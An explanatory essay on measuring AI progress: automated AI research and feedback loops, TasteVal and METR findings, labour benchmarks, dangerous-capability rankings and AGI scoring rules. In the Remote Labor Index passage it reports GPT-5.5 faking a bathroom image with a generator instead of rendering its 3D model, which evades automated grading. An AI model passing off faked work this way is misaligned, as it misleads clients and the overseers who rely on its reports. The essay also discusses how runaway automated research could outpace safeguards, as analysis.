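Suppose AI makes a share p of the work k times as fast. The rest takes as long as before, so the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work affected | Speed-up if that share is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

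Most of the potential gain comes when AI takes over the last few tasks that still require a person, which are likely to include choosing experiments and setting research directions.

In 2025, an AI system helped to build its successor, as Good predicted, but the effect was too small to call an explosion. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent built on Gemini models, made one routine used in training Gemini 23% faster. That cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which is what the formula gives for a routine that took up about 5% of the time.

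The formula describes a single project, but laboratories run many projects on a limited supply of chips. Suppose a laboratory's staff can program 80 experiments a week and its chips can run 100. If AI makes the programming ten times as fast, the staff can prepare 800 experiments a week, but the chips can still run only 100, so the pace rises by just 25%. More chips would help, but they require factories and power stations, which an automated researcher can't produce through research alone.

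The laboratory could still gain a lot by picking the best 100 of the 800. When computing is scarce, good judgement about which experiments to run is worth more than fast programming.

### Choosing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) designed *TasteVal* to measure that judgement separately from programming skill. The model being tested, the "Researcher", can't write or run experiment code. It describes an experiment in words to a second model, the "Coder" (always Claude Opus 4.8), which runs it and sends back a report. The Researcher then decides what to try next. It has up to 120 hours, and its experiments can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip.

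Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a similar task that they didn't use. In that task, the Researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of messy web text in nine languages, from 1.47 billion in Mandarin down to 12 million in Zulu, and must choose 500 million to train a small language model. Every language counts equally in the score, so the Researcher has to decide how often to repeat the scarce Zulu text.

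Twenty-four experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind attempted the tasks under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the standard. A model's score is the computing the expert needed to reach a given result divided by the computing the model needed, so a model that reaches it in 20 hours when the expert took 40 scores 2.

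Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), while GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The best models' scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled every three months since. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an attempt by an expert, most of which was salary.

The same runs look less dramatic when judged by the quality of the final result, regardless of how much computing it took. By that measure, the models have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. They are reaching expert results much more quickly, but they aren't pulling away from the experts at the same rate. Reaching those results sooner helps a laboratory that is short of chips, but the quality of the final result matters more for a breakthrough.

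The models also produced nothing very original, but neither did the humans. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component missing from the published literature. Neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. Of the human submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts, 8% modified a part, and none invented one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for inventions, or the tasks may not require any.

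The experts were better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and ignored any single gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Models also depended on a clear score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the results of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could have been due to chance. Research at a leading laboratory seldom comes with a fast, accurate score, so 2.3 is probably too high for the real job. On the other hand, a laboratory could spend far more than $282 on each attempt.

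More reasoning may also replace some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while it waited for results, and it began writing down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run early. It then needed about 28% less experimental computing for the same result, though the margin of error includes no reduction, and the total cost was 53% higher. If the effect is real, it would ease the bottleneck somewhat, but the extra reasoning also uses chips.

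### Finding new ideas

TasteVal gives the Researcher a problem, so it can't measure whether a model would choose a good one. Anthropic ran a closer test of this in August 2026, using 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experienced researchers had compared. Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice about 77% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. The test also measures agreement with researchers' taste, not whether the research would have worked.

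*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, without having seen the paper. The human technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of its gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Owen and Bye conclude that AI can't yet automate AI R&D but will claim otherwise.

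This test was harsher than TasteVal and in one way unfair, because Epoch AI compared the agents with an idea that had already succeeded, and human researchers also try many ideas that fail. A fairer comparison would give a group of experts the same instructions and budget and count how many came up with anything as good. The test also used only one technique, but its result fits TasteVal's finding that models improve results by tuning and combining known methods. A system can be very useful in that way without automating the part of research that still requires people.

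### What two laboratories found

Benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up a whole laboratory, because they leave out the time researchers spend waiting for chips and in meetings. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concluded that the company's AI research had not significantly accelerated end to end. AI was taking over parts of the work, but people were still involved.

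Six weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This need not contradict the October finding, because the article uses the term to cover AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models, and Google had already reported some of that. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but a company can release more versions of one generation without making faster progress.

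Anthropic seems to have sped up more. METR spent eleven weeks there between August and October, examining internal test results, staff surveys, and data on computing and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI did account for 80% of the extra pace, it alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. The formula gives the same speedup when AI does half the work ten times as fast.

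The doubling is far from certain. The estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. At the low end, Anthropic's experience would hardly differ from Google's. Outsiders can't narrow the range because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways anyway.

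*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; "RSI" is recursive self-improvement) stresses that METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further. This supports the prospect of an explosion less than it seems to, because a shortage of chips or good ideas might not show until the faster parts of the work had run well ahead of the slower ones.

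### Is it separate from language?

Every system in these tests is built on a language model. TasteVal's Researcher works entirely by reading and writing, even on tasks that involve images, where it can work on improving a vision model. Someone who ranks language first could therefore count automated research as another capability that language made possible.

Language ability is clearly not enough for choosing experiments well, though. GPT-4 wrote fluent English and passed the bar exam, but it was about a thirtieth as efficient as the experts on TasteVal. OpenAI's o1, which reasoned at length before answering, was about a fourteenth as efficient. Nearly all the improvement in choosing experiments came after models could already converse well, so conversation and choosing experiments are different capabilities under any definition that includes a level of performance.

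Machines have done parts of AI research without language, but it is less clear whether they could do all of it. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google trained a small network by trial and error to design other networks, and some of its designs rivalled the best human ones. The small network had no knowledge of the research literature. It had to train 12,800 networks to find a good image classifier, using 800 graphics processors at once, and it could choose only among options that Zoph and Le had laid out. A model trained on the literature can skip most of those attempts, and it can move from choosing data to fixing a training run without researchers defining a new set of options for each task.

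Language is probably the practical route to a general AI researcher, though others are conceivable, so it deserves some of the credit for whatever research agents achieve. Automating research is still a separate milestone, because a system can be good with language without being a good researcher.

### How to tell whether the feedback is real

Good's intelligence explosion requires a feedback loop in which each improvement in AI speeds up the next one by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Faster research alone isn't enough. Compilers, which translate programs into a form a computer can run, made software research much faster, but they didn't design better compilers.

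A simple model makes the condition exact. Suppose each doubling of AI's capability makes research f times as fast, while the next doubling takes d times as much work. If one doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 12 × d/f, so progress explodes only if f is greater than d. With d = 1.5 and f = 2, the doublings take 12 months, then 9, then 6.75, and any number of them would fit into four years unless something else, such as the supply of chips, limited progress. With d = 1.5 and f = 1.2, they take 12 months, then 15, then almost 19, even though AI still speeds up research.

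Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a test Anthropic has set itself, which requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. AI, rather than computing or other inputs, must also plausibly be the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though they agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the review.

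Passing Anthropic's test would be an important result, but it would show only that AI had doubled the pace once. Cotra warns that superintelligence could follow within a year if "acceleration compounds". Finding out whether it does requires f for several generations of models and an estimate of d.

Jaffe and Sherburn attempt a calculation of this kind, using an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, progress sustains itself only if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raises research effort by about 17%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated about 9%, but they left out research taste. On TasteVal's recent trend, each point also makes computing spent on experiments about 16% more productive. Including this effect makes progress self-sustaining for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider likely, as long as AI directs every experiment and no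 research money goes to people. If people still take a third of the budget, progress is not self-sustaining when experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results extrapolations, not forecasts, and assume that a trend measured on one chip holds for a whole laboratory.

For more convincing evidence, a laboratory could randomly assign similar projects to teams with its newest model, its previous model or no AI, and give every team the same computing power. It would measure how much each team reduced the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed score, and repeat the comparison with the next model. If each model brought a larger gain than the last, and the gains grew faster than the work became harder, the results would confirm a feedback loop in which better models speed up the research that produces their successors.

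Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are a poor substitute for measurement. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a METR trial in which 16 programmers worked through 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools are far better now, but people may be no better at judging how much time the tools save them.

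Sarma and colleagues consider the acceleration of AI research the best early sign of rapid gains in capability, and want laboratories to track it in a standard format that they could share if necessary. They expect competition to make companies reluctant to share this information, and Anthropic's redactions support that expectation. They also suggest reconsidering long timelines once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Reaching that share would be a poor reason by itself to do so, since automating half the work can at most double the pace, and may hardly change it in a laboratory limited by its supply of chips.

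## Ranking capabilities by their effects on work and safety

The speed of AI progress matters to people who don't build AI mainly because it affects their jobs and safety. One common ranking therefore orders capabilities by how much paid work they change, and another by how much harm they allow.

### Office work, physical work and pictures

Most office work depends on language and, increasingly, code. Physical work needs perception and movement, while image and video generation matter most to illustrators, advertisers and film-makers. The United States has about 18 million office and administrative support workers and roughly 14 million people who drive or move goods, but only about 250,000 graphic designers. A tool that automated 2% of office support work would affect more working hours than one that replaced every graphic designer.

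Office work is also the best-measured AI capability. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals based the tasks on their own work, and a task took an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared a model's work with a person's without knowing which was which. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human expert's 47.6% of the time. The result is more credible because OpenAI built the test and a competitor's model scored highest, but human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

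Some of this depends on vision as well as language. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. The researchers gave it a prompt that, among other things, told it to convert its files to images and check the layout. It went from visually inspecting its work in 15% of cases to 97%, the squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

The same generation of models failed at almost all the freelance projects they were tested on. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that people had already completed, mostly freelancers on Upwork. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and three reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. These were mostly cheap and together made up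 1.2% of the total value.

Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of work. GDPval leans towards documents, spreadsheets and slides, whereas the Remote Labor Index includes architecture, animation and games. On the index, agents delivered eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes, and houses that changed appearance from one view to the next. Logos and advertisements were among the few things the agents did well, so generating single images wasn't the main weakness. Many failures occurred because the agents couldn't inspect and fix their work, which takes perception and skill with professional software.

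Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports Anthropic figures showing that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, about twice GPT-6 Astra's score. Greater resources explain some of the gain. The original agents could spend up to $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, while Fable 5 had $150 and a second agent that criticised its drafts.

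The projects that took people longest were no harder for the models than the short ones. METR's time horizons, which work well for software, are therefore a poor guide to when AI will take over other remote work. Grading the projects still requires people. An automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator instead of producing it from its crude 3D model, and a judge could catch that only by opening the 3D model.

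For written work, there may be no single milestone to rank. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks, and found that AI had improved broadly and continuously, with little sign of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both leave out physical work, so neither can show whether AI will eventually change physical work more than office work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, with self-driving cars the notable exception. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a set of simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, more than double GPT-6 Astra's score, but Anthropic ran that test itself, and real kitchens are harder than simulated ones. Language and coding rank first in economic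 effect for now, but physical work could overtake them.

### What employers have adopted

High scores on these tests don't mean that AI can do whole jobs. The tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas an employee often has to find out what the task is (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). Brand and Burnham's organisation, Epoch AI, tried models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. The best scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), which a model could get without finishing any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

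Even a model that could do every task in a job might not eliminate that job. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) notes that customers may want to deal with a person, that institutions may need someone to hold accountable, and that lower prices can increase demand.

Online freelancing should show the effects early, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer can stop posting jobs. *Toward Better AI Milestones* suggested looking for such effects in the number, type and price of online freelance jobs. In 2025, Upwork postings fell by 32% for writing, 27% for IT and networking, and 20% for translation, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). The number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in early 2026 while average income per contract fell by 13%, so total spending on them grew by about 65%. Cheaper pictures and videos may have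 increased demand, which would be consistent with OpenAI's argument, but the category also includes other AI work.

These figures can't establish that AI caused the changes. The whole market shrank by 19.1% in the first half of 2026, so weak demand or clients moving to other sites may explain part of the decline. Comparing jobs by how exposed they are to language models gives better evidence. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a UCLA study that followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the most exposed categories fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Education, work history and client ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired, while price became a better one. A slump could make clients more careful about price, but it wouldn't obviously make a freelancer's record matter less in the jobs that language models do well.

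Effects on the whole economy take longer to appear. Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than the list of benchmarks on which it beats people. They partly attribute this to the benchmarks, which often cover only easily graded work and compare new models with older ones instead of with people. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index largely avoid both problems, because people judge the results against a professional's work.

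Slow adoption is another likely reason. Patwardhan and colleagues note that new technologies often take years or decades to spread, so figures for use and economic growth lag behind what a technology can do. The economic ranking is therefore based mostly on test results, with some evidence from freelancing.

### Three dangerous capabilities

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) ranks capabilities by danger and singles out three: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research and development. Hendrycks and Wang also worked on the Remote Labor Index, so they have ranked capabilities by their effects on work as well as by danger.

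They want policy to depend on these capabilities rather than on whether AI has reached AGI. People define AGI differently, and AI's abilities are uneven and won't all arrive at once, so there will be no clear point at which AI becomes AGI. A system might be able to help someone make a biological weapon and still not count as AGI because it can't fold clothes. A government that waited for AGI before acting would then be too late.

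The first two capabilities are on the list because Hendrycks and colleagues think they help attackers more than defenders. An AI that finds software flaws can help a company fix them, so a frequently updated web browser may end up safer. But power grids and water systems can run outdated software for years because operators can't easily interrupt them to install a fix. An engineered virus could spread much faster than anyone could develop a treatment. Autonomous research is on the list mainly because of the feedback loop, which could improve AI faster than people can improve its safeguards.

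Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that specific capabilities give clearer measures of progress and risk than AGI does. Cybersecurity, virology and AI research are much better defined than AGI, but measuring them is still difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, so the test cannot measure further improvement. Some models had beaten experts on virology tests by 2025, but answering questions is easier than growing a virus in a laboratory. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

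The leading developers' safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, mostly cover biological weapons, hacking and automated research. OpenAI tracks all three, along with chemical weapons. Google DeepMind also covers all three, and in September 2025 it added harmful manipulation, which would move language up the danger ranking because persuasion relies heavily on words. Anthropic's thresholds have centred on weapons and automated research, while it has dealt with hacking largely through safeguards on particular models. This agreement is only modest evidence that the list is right, since the companies read one another's frameworks and all favour harms they can test for.

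### Where the rankings disagree

The table rates three capabilities by enabling power, by the amount of paid work they could change, and by danger. The ratings are rough, and the one for physical work assumes that robots become reliable and affordable.

| Capability | Enabling power | Paid work | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot language use | High: one model can attempt a vast range of tasks | Medium: it touches most office work, but people must check the results | Low: it gives little expert help |
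| Handling objects in unfamiliar places | Low: software and mathematics don't need it | High: tens of millions of people do such work in the United States alone | Low: it adds little to an attacker's options |
| Expert virology | Low: few abilities outside biology need it | Low: few people work as virologists | High: an engineered virus could spread around the world |

A different capability ranks first in each column. A labour ministry that used the danger ranking would prepare for AI that can do virology and overlook warehouse robots, and a security agency that used the economic ranking would make the opposite mistake. Autonomous coding is the main case where the rankings nearly agree, with medium enabling power, high economic effect and high danger.

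### Access and safeguards

The danger a model poses depends on who can use it and what it will do for them, as well as on its capabilities. A ranking of capabilities by danger seems to overlook this. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos.

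A rough formula shows how much access can matter:

expected harm = users × share who attempt an attack × chance of success × damage

If a million people can use a model and one in 100,000 would attempt an attack with it, we should expect ten attempts. If the developer gives access to only 1,000 vetted users, each with a one-in-a-million chance of trying, the expected number falls to 0.001, even though the model is equally capable.

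That is a good objection to judging a product's danger by its test scores, but the ranking is still useful. With the same users and no safeguards, expert virology is far more dangerous than drawing logos. Developers also need to know what a model can do before deciding how much protection it needs. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, questions about biology and chemistry trigger a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 but not in Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less dangerous in those areas.

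Safeguards also work only while the developer controls the model. Once a company publishes a model's weights, other people can remove the safeguards, and the company can't take the weights back. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore oppose publishing the weights of any model that could help create weapons of mass destruction. They accept that restricting access is not a permanent defence, but think it gives governments time to prepare.

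Restricting customers' access does much less to reduce the risks of autonomous AI research, because the most important user is the developer. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, one of its two main questions was whether using the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic. If the answer had been yes, withholding the model from the public would not have removed the danger.

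## Scores that combine many capabilities

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to watch for specific dangerous capabilities, partly because people can't agree on what AGI means. Later in 2025, *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and 31 other researchers, defined it as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each.

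On this view, no single capability is the decisive milestone, and researchers should track progress by testing a whole set of abilities. This approach is attractive because chess and the Turing test both turned out to have shortcuts. But someone still has to choose which abilities to include and how much each one counts, so the disagreement about language and vision becomes a disagreement about how much weight to give each.

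### Four lists of abilities

*Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, rates a system separately on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. The performance levels are "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person), "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" (the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults), and "superhuman". The paper doesn't fix a list of tasks, so neither language nor vision has a set weight. Its examples still favour language, because it rates ChatGPT as emerging AGI, the lowest general level, and image generators such as DALL·E 2 as expert but narrow.

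The OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries, published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They rate AI from 1 to 5, where 5 means fully matching people, on nine scales: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. In the first ratings, which covered systems up to late 2024, language and vision each scored 3, and no scale scored higher. The last two, which cover robots, scored 2. The OECD doesn't add the scales up, but an equally weighted total would give robots two-ninths of the weight, twice as much as language or vision.

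Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills out. They took their list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by working out which scores on mental tests tend to rise and fall together. It gives ten domains, each worth 10% of the total:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
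| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Reading and writing therefore counts exactly as much as visual processing. Within visual processing, interpreting images and video is worth four points, generating them three, visual reasoning two and scanning a scene one. A third of GPT-5's gain came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 got nothing. (The zero for vision fits the text-only GPT-4 that the public first used. OpenAI added image input later in 2023.)

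Giving language and vision equal weight is a little misleading. A system that could only read and write could still earn most of the points for knowledge and mathematics, while one that could only see wouldn't understand the questions. Hendrycks and colleagues call the domains deeply interdependent, but equal weights don't reflect that.

The most recent list, from Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), has eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Language and vision are not separate faculties. Reading a printed page falls under visual perception, while taking in text directly as tokens is a separate kind of perception that people don't have.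 Writing is a form of generation, and acquiring a new language falls under learning.

Image generation is worth three points out of a hundred in the other scheme, but it isn't on Burnell and colleagues' list. They started from human abilities, and they mention producing images directly only as an example of something AI can do and people can't.

Burnell and colleagues propose giving AI systems private tests of each of ten faculties, and giving the same tests, with the same tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system's score for each faculty is the percentage of people it beats. The paper profiles only three imaginary systems. Scoring real ones would have been premature, because they found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

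### Average or minimum

Suppose system A scores 90 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth, while system B scores 70 in all ten. Which is more advanced?

| Way of combining the scores | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 90 | 70 |
| Average | 81 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 70 |
| Minimum | 0 | 70 |

Two people can accept every test result and still give opposite answers, because they combine the scores differently. Hendrycks and colleagues use the average, so they would pick A. *Levels of AGI* requires a system to perform at a given level on *most* tasks to reach that level. This works much like a median, so A's gap doesn't count against it at all. Burnell and colleagues avoid a single score, but one of their main thresholds is beating the median person in all ten faculties, which depends on the system's minimum score across them. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist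 Anthony Aguirre, also uses something like a minimum. It requires AGI to combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, so a brilliant system that needs constant supervision doesn't qualify.

Changing the weights can also reverse the order. If the domain that A lacks counts for a share w of the total, A's weighted average is 90 × (1 − w), which drops below 70 once w is more than about 22%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of how to judge claims about AGI, finds that the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory specifies the domains but not the weights or the combining rule, so whoever builds the score must choose both.

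Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets brilliance in one domain make up for total failure in another. The alternative uses a family of means:

M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. M is the ordinary average when p = 1. It approaches the geometric mean (the nth root of the scores' product) as p approaches 0, and the lowest score when p is very negative. Fourati averages M over all values of p from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58 (a point above the published total) to 24, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7.

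Those exact numbers aren't very reliable. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. Replacing them with a thousandth of full marks would give about 31, though no memory test is precise enough to distinguish between the two replacement values. Fourati also points out that 24 is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where versions of the model scored between 10% and 18%. Scores on an easier benchmark would have been closer to the ordinary average.

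The effect of filling a gap is more informative. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 whose score for storing long-term memories rises from 0 to 30, with everything else unchanged. The ordinary average rises only from 58 to 61, but the geometric mean rises from 16 to 55. In the earlier example, A overtakes B on the geometric mean once its score for the missing ability reaches about 7.

The rule for combining scores determines how much each capability counts. Under an equally weighted average, ten more points in mathematics raise the overall score as much as ten more in memory, so no milestone matters more than another. If the overall score is instead the lowest individual score, only progress on the system's weakest capability can raise it. A developer choosing what to work on next would therefore have different priorities under the two rules.

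Hendrycks and colleagues say that AGI means a score of 100%, and a system with full marks in every domain would score 100% under any of these rules. The rules differ in how they describe systems that are partway there, which includes every system built so far.

### When a gap is a bottleneck

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part. That comparison supports using something like the lowest of a system's capability scores, so the average is an odd choice. They partly concede this. A system that scored zero on storing memories could still score 90% overall, but they say it would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the score for each capability along with the total.

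A strict minimum has worse problems. Someone born blind could not earn most of the ten points for visual processing, or many of the four for visual working memory. A blind physics professor would therefore score 0, which makes the minimum a poor measure of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues note that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. Blindness does rule out some jobs, such as flying an airliner, so a missing ability can be a bottleneck for a particular task without being one for general intelligence.

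A weakness doesn't limit a model's performance on a task if a tool can do the same work. An accountant who can't multiply six-digit numbers in their head can use a calculator. AI developers use similar workarounds. A model that can't store new memories can keep an entire software project in its input, and one that misremembers facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality.

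That criticism is too harsh about searching for facts, which people also do. It is more convincing about memory. Rereading everything for each answer takes a lot of computation, long inputs can overload the model's attention, and the method fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. A search engine also can't find what a colleague explained unless somebody wrote it down.

We can test whether a low score on one capability is a real bottleneck by giving the system a tool that compensates for it and checking whether the system finishes the whole job at an acceptable cost and error rate. The result may depend on the job. For example, writing code helps models with visual puzzles but doesn't help robots that have to react immediately.

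Burnell and colleagues also favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. They acknowledge that if a system can search the internet during a memory test, the test measures searching. They also acknowledge that better software around the model can raise its score, making the model seem more intelligent when it hasn't changed. This happened with a much-publicised score six months after they wrote.

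### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

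OpenAI's leaders didn't agree with one another either. About a week before the launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had not quite reached AGI but would have an internal system worth calling that by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put progress at 80% at about the same time. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) collects these statements.

Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early backer, reaching AGI would have ended some of Microsoft's rights to the technology. From October 2025, the agreement required a panel of independent experts to confirm that OpenAI had reached AGI. In April 2026 the companies replaced those terms with fixed dates, 2030 for the payments to Microsoft and 2032 for its licence, according to Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026). An announcement by OpenAI that it has reached AGI would now be weaker evidence,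 because it would no longer affect Microsoft's rights or need the experts' confirmation.

How Astra fares depends on the definition:

- **Economic value.** OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks, according to EconoTimes (2026). Since Astra completed only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, it probably falls well short.
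- **Open-ended language.** Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because people could ask them for anything. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports this view, on which language is "AGI-complete", a close relative of the older claim that some tasks are AI-complete. Astra qualifies, but so did its predecessors of 2023.
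- **Efficient learning.** The AGI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and learn better from much less reading. Astra, which OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 graphics processors, clearly fails.

Agüera y Arcas judges generality by what a system can attempt, while Bach judges it by how the system learned. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, had a more practical complaint that Astra only did things he could do without it, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

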